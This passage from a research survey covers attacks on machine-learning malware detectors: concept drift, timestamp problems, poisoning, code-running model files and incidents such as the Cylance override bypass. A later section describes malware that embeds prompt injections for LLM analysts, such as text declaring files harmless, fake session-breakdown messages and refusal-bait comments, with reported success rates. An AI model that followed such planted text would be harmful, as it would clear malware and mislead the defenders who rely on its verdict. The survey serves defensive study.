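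They proposed three rules for a fair test. Every training file must be older than every test file. Harmless and malicious test files must come from the same period, or a model can tell them apart by the version of Android they were written for. The share of malware in the test must also match the share in real use. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test data, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even with the files in date order, but a program that flagged every app would have scored about 0.95.

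Pendlebury and colleagues also introduced a measure called area under time (AUT), which summarizes a detector's performance over N test periods:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

Here f(k) is the score in period k, usually F1. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7. Over 24 months, a neural network using Drebin's features had an AUT of 0.64, against 0.58 for Drebin. Drebin did better in the first few months, however, so a developer who retrains often might prefer it. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

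#### Newer measurements

Date order alone does not make a test reliable. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) compared two Android datasets that both follow the three rules and cover the same years. All five detectors tested did better on one dataset than on the other. Results also depended on the training year. On the harder dataset, Drebin's AUT for the following year was 0.71 when it trained on 2014 data, 0.75 on 2015, 0.63 on 2016 and 0.80 on 2017. MalScan beat Drebin when both trained on 2017 data but lost in the other three tests. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average and the spread over several splits.

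Where the apps come from can matter even more. Drebin scored 0.776 when Chow and colleagues trained and tested it on apps from Google Play, but 0.265 when they tested the same model on apps from other stores. This comparison used random samples from each group of stores, so it did not measure drift. When the malware came from one group of stores and the harmless apps from the other, Drebin scored as high as 0.899. When the stores were swapped in the test, the same model scored 0.082, which suggests it had mostly learned to recognize the store. Chow and colleagues found that 95% of the datasets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations.

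For Windows, *AsmRAG* (2026) tested an EMBER model on files from June 2023 to December 2024. Its F1 score fell steadily from 0.948 in the first of four periods to 0.905 in the last. The much larger drop in *TESSERACT* does not show that Windows detectors age more slowly, because F1 also depends on the share of malware in the test. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) provides better evidence. It tracked both platforms and found smoother changes on EMBER than on ELSA, its Android data. Performance often fell when the link between features and labels became less stable, and both performance and stability tended to recover after effective retraining.

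Drift can also affect programs that identify malware families. *AndroTruth* (2025) trained one on samples from before a cutoff year and tested it on later samples of the same families. The program's F1 score, averaged over families, was 43% with a 2020 cutoff and 62% with a 2022 cutoff. The later cutoff gave the program more training data, so the low score for 2020 may be partly due to too few examples.

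EMBER2024 is split by date, but its test set covers only the 12 weeks after the training period. Joyce and colleagues conclude that their features withstand several weeks of drift and that performance clearly drops on new families. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9971 on the full test set and 0.8992 on a second set with 2,709 malicious files from 75 new families. This is weaker evidence of a drop than it looks, because the full set had equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, whereas the second had 112 harmless files for every malicious one.

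That change alone lowers precision. At the reported recall of 94.48% and false-positive rate of 1%, 99% of alarms are correct in the balanced test, but only 46% would be correct in the second, even if the new families were just as easy to detect. The new families may well be harder to detect, but this comparison cannot show by how much.

The evidence is better for the 6,315 malicious files that antivirus engines initially missed. ROC AUC, which does not depend on the ratio of malicious to harmless files, fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542 on these files. Malware that evaded the engines was therefore also harder to detect for a model that had never seen it.

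#### Which date to trust

Windows programs carry a timestamp that is supposed to record when a developer compiled them. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared this timestamp with the date of first submission to VirusTotal for about 2.9 million programs in EMBER2024. The median gap was 204 days for harmless programs and 3,157 days, or more than eight years, for malware.

A large gap can be genuine, since an old program may reach VirusTotal late. But in the training set, 24% of the harmless files and 45% of the malicious ones had timestamps that Raff and Kapoor counted as obviously bad, for example because they were zero, lay in the future or matched at least 1,000 other files to the second. Malware authors falsify timestamps to mislead investigators, and honest developers sometimes replace them with a fixed value so that the same source code always produces an identical file.

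Raff and Kapoor then tried to recover the order of the files with machine learning. On the main test set, none of their models did better than the raw timestamp, which put 53% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers therefore need dates from outside the file.

*EXE-Bench* (2026) trained models on EMBER's 2017 data and tested them on 125,921 newer programs, sorted by timestamp into four-month periods from January 2019 to April 2022. It lacked first-submission dates for most of these programs because only 33% were on VirusTotal. The paper calls its use of timestamps sound, but results from EMBER2024 make that doubtful. In that dataset's test set, fewer than 30% of timestamps fell within 180 days of a file's first submission. If the programs in *EXE-Bench* are similar, many may be in the wrong period, which would tend to make the periods look more alike and the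 models appear to age less.

First-submission dates also have problems. Raff and Kapoor cite earlier work in which an antivirus company could have a file 100 days before VirusTotal did. Chow and colleagues found that, for Android apps, these dates matched the month of upload to Google Play only slightly better than random later dates did. For malware in 2023, they matched it no better than the random dates.

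### What date order means for poisoning results

Because the Jigsaw Puzzle and AndroVenom experiments used random splits, they do not show how long the poison would stay useful to an attacker.

Drift also inflates the attack success rate in any study that counts malware the detector would have missed anyway. If a detector's recall is 95% on a random split but 60% when it is trained on older files and tested on newer ones, the measured success rate is 40% instead of 5% before the attack has any effect. Severi and colleagues excluded such malware from their count.

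A backdoor could become weaker or stronger with time. In a model like Drebin with a threshold of 0, an app that scores 2 will pass if it carries a trigger that lowers the score by 3. If next year's version of the malware scores 3.5, the trigger will no longer be enough, and if it scores −0.5, it will pass without any trigger. Jigsaw Puzzle may be especially sensitive to such changes because its trigger depends on traits that one family's programs share. An attack that mislabels copies of one particular file is less vulnerable to drift, unless retraining removes the copies or the target changes.

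Ordinary drift could also hide an attack. Drebin's AUT varied by 17 percentage points between training years in Chow's test, so a developer who saw a two-point drop after retraining would have little reason to suspect poisoning. A better experiment would plant the poisoned files in one year's training data and report both recall and attack success for each month of the following year. Chow and colleagues leave the effect of their findings on tests under attack to future work.

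### Model files and libraries that run code

A detector also depends on other people's software. EMBER's first two extractors work only with old versions of LIEF, a library that parses Windows programs, and those versions have become harder to install. Joyce and colleagues switched to another library for EMBER2024. This ageing happens without an attacker, but a team that keeps an old library so that its features stay the same may miss security fixes.

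Downloaded models carry a more direct risk because many developers save models in Python's pickle format, which can run code when the file is loaded. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) compares running an untrusted model to running untrusted software. It describes CVE-2025-1550, a flaw disclosed in 2025 that let a model file run code through Keras, a popular machine-learning library, even in a supposedly safe format with the library's safe mode on. Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site scanned in 2026, added rules for this flaw, but other scanners on the site still missed examples weeks later.

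Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between March 25 and May 5, 2026. Their tool loads and runs each model and monitors what it does to the computer. It found 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, which is about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 scanned from that site. One opened a connection that gave an attacker remote control, and it had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times when the scan found it. Another collected information about the computer and sent it out.

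Four existing scanners detected 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41 malicious models that the new tool found. This comparison favors the new tool because it excludes any malicious models the tool missed. The tool would miss a model whose harmful code never runs during the test, for example.

The scan covered machine learning in general, not malware detectors, and the 2025 review by He and colleagues lists no attack of this kind on a malware detector. The risk to detectors is therefore an inference from the tools they share with other machine-learning systems. A team needs to download a model if it adapts a published neural network, but not if it trains decision trees on its own data.

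If such an attack succeeded, the code would have the same access to files as the program that loaded the model. On a training server, it might be able to change labels, replace the detector or copy the training data. An outsider would then have the direct access that many poisoning experiments assume. Formats that store only a model's numbers, such as SafeTensors, remove the danger when the model is loaded, but Digregorio and colleagues point out that the developer must still get the code that uses those numbers from somewhere.

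## Incidents in antivirus products and malware-sharing services

Public accounts of real attacks on malware detectors are rare. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organization MITRE, contained 68 case studies at the end of July 2026. Only four concerned the detection of malicious files: a flood of uploads to VirusTotal, an unfinished piece of malware, and tests by two security companies. Vendors and journalists have documented a few more cases. The table lists the main ones by date, along with one accident.

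| Date | What happened | Stage that failed | Learned model involved? | Who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Misleading uploads led antivirus companies to flag harmless software | Dataset and labels | None documented | Unknown |
| 2019 | Malware got past the antivirus product Cylance | Deployment | Yes | Researchers |
| 2020 | Copies of one ransomware program flooded VirusTotal | Dataset | ATLAS says so but gives no measurements | Unknown |
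| July 2024 | An update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers | Updates | No | Nobody (the company's own error) |
| 2025–2026 | Malware carried text meant to mislead language models | Deployment | Yes, language models | Various authors, including two state-linked groups |

### False alarms that spread between companies

When one antivirus company wrongly flags a harmless program, others may repeat the mistake, because they share files and verdicts. According to Kaspersky Lab (2015), an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012 and caused false alarms at several companies, including Kaspersky. Kaspersky told Reuters that in November 2012 somebody had manipulated it into flagging files from the Chinese internet company Tencent, the Russian email provider Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

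In such an attack, according to Reuters, somebody could alter a copy of a common harmless file so that it looks malicious, then submit it for analysis. If the copy is still close enough to the original, a company that adds a detection for the copy may flag the original too. A loosely written signature is enough to cause this, and none of the accounts mentions a learned detector. But a detector trained on the resulting labels could have learned the same mistake, as Lan and colleagues later showed in the laboratory with TikTok.

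Leading vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare findings and work out the motive. Two years later, Kaspersky wrote that it was still unclear who was responsible.

By then, Kaspersky itself had been accused of similar attacks. *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) quoted two former employees who said that the company had secretly tricked competitors' products into flagging harmless files, beginning more than a decade earlier. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said that some products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. They said Microsoft was an attractive target because many smaller companies followed its lead. The company and its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, denied the allegations.

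The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, gave a third version to Krebs on Security (2015), a security news site. He said both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted other firms' verdicts. In its statement, Kaspersky also mentions an earlier experiment, which it says it discussed with the rest of the industry.

Dr.Web's chief was describing his own company's conduct as well as a rival's, so his claim that such tests took place is fairly credible. But a test meant to expose copying is different from a secret campaign to damage competitors' products, and the public evidence for a campaign comes from two anonymous people. None of these accounts contains evidence that Kaspersky was behind the 2012 uploads.

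### The ransomware copies on VirusTotal

In the case ATLAS calls "VirusTotal Poisoning", researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that somebody had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, code that was 74% to 98% similar, and the same compilation time. The researchers concluded that somebody had used a public tool to rewrite one program's code repeatedly. Many of the resulting files did not run, but several vendors still classified them as members of the family.

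The ATLAS entry also states that the copies poisoned the data used to train models to recognize this ransomware. It does not name a model, give the number of files or report any detector's accuracy before and after the uploads, and it cites no references. AVID repeats the account, but it credits the same McAfee team and describes its entry as an ATLAS case study, so it is not an independent source. The flood of uploads is reasonably well documented, but the claim that it damaged a model is an inference.

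The wrong verdicts may also have done less harm than the word "poisoning" suggests. A broken copy of ransomware does no damage, but a vendor that recognizes most of its code has good reason to give it the family's name. The clearest effect was that copies of one program inflated the statistics on the whole family's activity. A classifier trained on them might have given that program too much weight, though a near-duplicate filter would probably have removed many of the copies.

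Nobody has publicly identified the uploader or the motive. A criminal trying to confuse vendors and a hobbyist testing a code-rewriting tool could have left much the same evidence.

### An override in Cylance's product

In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past Cylance, an antivirus product whose main component was a machine-learning model. Skylight's researchers had read Cylance's public talks and patent filings and then examined the product on their own computer. According to ATLAS, they learned from detailed logs how the product combined its components' scores. They discovered a second model that could override the first.

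In simplified form, let s(x) be the main model's score for a file, t its threshold and g(x) the second model's answer, with 1 meaning that the file is trustworthy. The product flagged a file only if

s(x) > t and g(x) = 0.

An attacker who could trigger the override, making g(x) equal 1, did not have to lower the score s(x). Such overrides are useful to vendors because they can stop false alarms on popular software without retraining the main model. But if an attacker can imitate the features that trigger an override, malware can get the same exemption.

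The method's success rate is disputed. *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, from TechTarget, reports that Skylight succeeded with all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, gave the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%. It considered the effort required low in either case.

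On July 21, three days after Skylight's post, Cylance, by then part of BlackBerry, replied that the method was not universal and bypassed only one of the product's components in certain circumstances. The AI Incident Database preserves the reply. Cylance had already fixed the version that scored files on its servers, and it promised an update for customers' computers within days. SecurityWeek described the company as downplaying the problem.

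The two sides may have been measuring different things, since other defenses can still stop a file that passes the model when it runs. Even the lower figure would mean that the component meant to recognize malware had failed seriously. All the published rates come from tests and do not show whether any criminal used the flaw against customers.

Skylight had the real detector, as any customer did, so it could study how the parts fitted together and did not need a surrogate. Keeping the main model's weights secret would not have protected the product, because the override was visible in its logs.

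### An update that crashed eight million computers

CrowdStrike sells a program called a sensor that monitors customers' computers for attacks. On July 19, 2024, the company sent a new configuration file to its Windows sensors, and more than eight million computers crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The file contained rules for recognizing suspicious behavior. No attacker or learned model was involved in the failure.

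The error dated from February, when CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule for detecting new attack techniques that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* explains that these rules had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Testing missed the mistake partly because the first rules accepted anything in the last field. The July file required the sensor to check the 21st value, which the code didn't supply.

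The sensor then read memory beyond the end of its list. Because it did this inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that an attacker could not have used the error to run code or gain extra privileges. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by July 29, and that the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

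A learned detector could fail in a similar way if its feature extractor and classifier did not match. Different versions of EMBER's extractor produce feature lists of different lengths, so updating only the extractor or only the classifier could cause this. A well-written program would report an error and keep running, but it would also need a rule for files it could not classify until the mismatch was fixed. Either blocking or accepting all of them could do a lot of damage.

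The outage also shows that updating faster to counter concept drift or copied detectors carries a risk. CrowdStrike was distributing rules for new attack techniques, which customers want quickly, but each rapid update is another chance to distribute a mistake. If the company had first sent the file to a random 1% of the computers that crashed, and had stopped when those failed, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million, but the other customers would have waited longer for the new rules.

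### Text written for language-model analysts

Some security teams now give a suspicious file, or text extracted from it, to a large language model and ask what the file does. The model receives the question and the file's contents together as text, so it may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. A detector like Drebin does not have this weakness, because a sentence inside an app could at most be one more string with a weight.

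Fetterman (2026) tracked this kind of malware for Cisco Talos, the network company's threat research group. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* describes 84 samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The first family, FRUITSHELL, is a simple script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It begins with a comment that falsely describes the script as harmless. The comment has no effect when the script runs.

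Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors. This is good evidence that malware authors expect language models to read their files, but weak evidence that the comment works. Copying it takes almost no effort, so an author might include it even if it seemed very unlikely to work.

The first public report of malware designed to mislead a language model was Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025). It describes Skynet, a Windows program that someone in the Netherlands uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The program looked unfinished, and it displayed the data it collected without sending it to anyone. It contained an instruction meant to make a language model declare the file clean, but when Check Point tested the file on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both continued their analysis.

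#### From prototypes to state-linked groups

The 2026 cases look more serious, mainly because of who seems to be behind them. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from SentinelOne's research arm SentinelLABS, analyzes a program for Apple computers that steals browser data and passwords and lets its operator run commands. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to a group of malware aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages indicating that the analysis session has broken down, which are meant to make a language model stop or refuse to continue the analysis.

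SentinelLABS does not report testing whether the messages work. No static engine on VirusTotal had detected the file as of June 23, a month after its upload. That does not show whether the messages work, because conventional scanners do not follow instructions in a file. Apple's built-in protection already blocked that exact file.

*GuardBreaker* (2026), from the Slovak antivirus company ESET, describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script installs a program that downloads more malware. It also contains a comment with a dangerous request that language models normally refuse. ESET believes the group hoped that a model would refuse the request and stop analyzing the script before it reached the malicious code.

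Whether the trick works depends largely on how the surrounding system handles a refusal. The malware gets through if the system treats a refusal as a clean verdict. If the system sends the file to a human analyst instead, the comment draws attention to the malware, although someone who submitted thousands of such files could still waste the analysts' time.

#### How often the text works

The most detailed test comes from Cloudflare, an internet company whose customers can run small programs called Workers on its network. In March 2026, Cloudflare found Workers containing text meant to manipulate its AI-based review. For *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026), it inserted similar text into 100 programs already known to be malicious or abusive, then had seven models judge the programs over a total of 18,400 calls.

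In the full test, the text's effect depended strongly on the model and the file, although early results had suggested that it mostly backfired. One variant lowered the share of malicious programs detected by one of the faster and cheaper models from 90% to 67%. In the files where the text worked best, detection across all seven models fell to 53%.

The 18,400 calls covered only 100 programs, with about 26 calls for each program and model. All of the programs were malicious or abusive, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a model that flagged everything would have appeared immune to manipulation. Cloudflare also inserted the text itself, so the results do not show how often the attackers' own Workers would have passed.

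According to Fetterman, the most effective techniques got the result the attacker wanted in roughly 35% of tests. Like Cloudflare's figures, this rate describes a language model's answers in a test, not how often victims' complete defenses failed. Both results are still much worse for defenders than Check Point's two successful analyses in 2025, and an attacker can add the text with almost no effort.

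He also argues that such text is always detectable because it has to be readable. This is true in that a filter can scan whatever the language model reads. But the filter must also distinguish instructions from the comments, error messages and help text in ordinary software, and its false-positive rate would matter as much as any other detector's.

Fetterman and SentinelLABS both recommend treating everything in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. This is hard because, as ESET points out, current language models cannot dependably separate the two. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, recommends combining AI analysis with sandboxes, reputation data and human experts. A sandbox records what a program does, regardless of the comments in its code. Janosik adds that some of these layers may be cheaper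 and more reliable than a complex model.

### Why quiet attacks are missing from the record

ATLAS labels 50 of its 68 cases as exercises and 18 as incidents. This ratio mostly reflects who publishes, because researchers want credit for a successful attack, while criminals want to keep using it. Moderate losses at each step between an attack and its publication can make criminal attacks look rarer than demonstrations even when they are more common. As an invented example, suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks, of which victims notice ten, recognize five as deliberate tampering and publish one. If researchers carry out ten demonstrations and publish them all, the public record contains ten demonstrations for each criminal attack, although criminals attacked ten times as often.

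Some attacks are also much easier to notice than others. Customers complain when a product deletes harmless software, but if a poisoned detector misses one malware family and otherwise works normally, the vendor may see only a few more missed files and blame concept drift. False alarms may therefore be prominent in the 2012 case because they are easy to notice, as well as because attackers prefer them. Even false alarms can be hard to trace. Security executives told Reuters that antivirus programs produce them for many reasons and that companies catch many incidents after only a few customers are affected.

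Extraction can leave no trace if the attacker queries a scanner on a disconnected computer, as Rigaki and Garcia did. In a February 2026 incident listed in ATLAS, the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of using about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy abilities of its model Claude. Anthropic, by contrast, could detect the queries because they went through its own servers.

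As of July 2026, ATLAS had no poisoning or extraction case against a malware detector more recent than Kaspersky's 2021 test on one of its own models. The closest extraction case involving another security product dates from 2019, when researchers copied Proofpoint's email filter and used the copy to write messages that got past the original. Because successful copying leaves few traces, the lack of newer cases is only weak evidence that criminals are not copying detectors.

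Criminals also do much of their preparation in private. *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on one group that tested its malware against security products before using it. A vendor normally sees only the version the attacker releases, and may not see even that.

Incident records can exaggerate as well as undercount. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, describes Gaslight as causing analysis tools to misread files or give up, which enables data theft. SentinelLABS had reported only that this was the aim. ATLAS lists Skynet as an incident by an "unknown threat actor", although Check Point could only guess why somebody wrote it. ATLAS also dates the Cylance case to September 2019, seven weeks after the vendor announced its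 fix.

Incident counts also depend on who checks them. Sophos reviewed 86 customer cases from the year to June 2026 that its staff had tagged as involving AI, and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. Its analysts found four more cases, which had not been tagged, through their own investigations. This brought the confirmed total to 38, less than half the number tagged.

Vendor logs can reveal attacks that no victim reports. Apruzzese and colleagues found the altered phishing pages that are now an ATLAS incident only because a security company let them search its logs. An equivalent search for poisoning would have to cover the files a vendor trained on, where they came from and how their labels changed.
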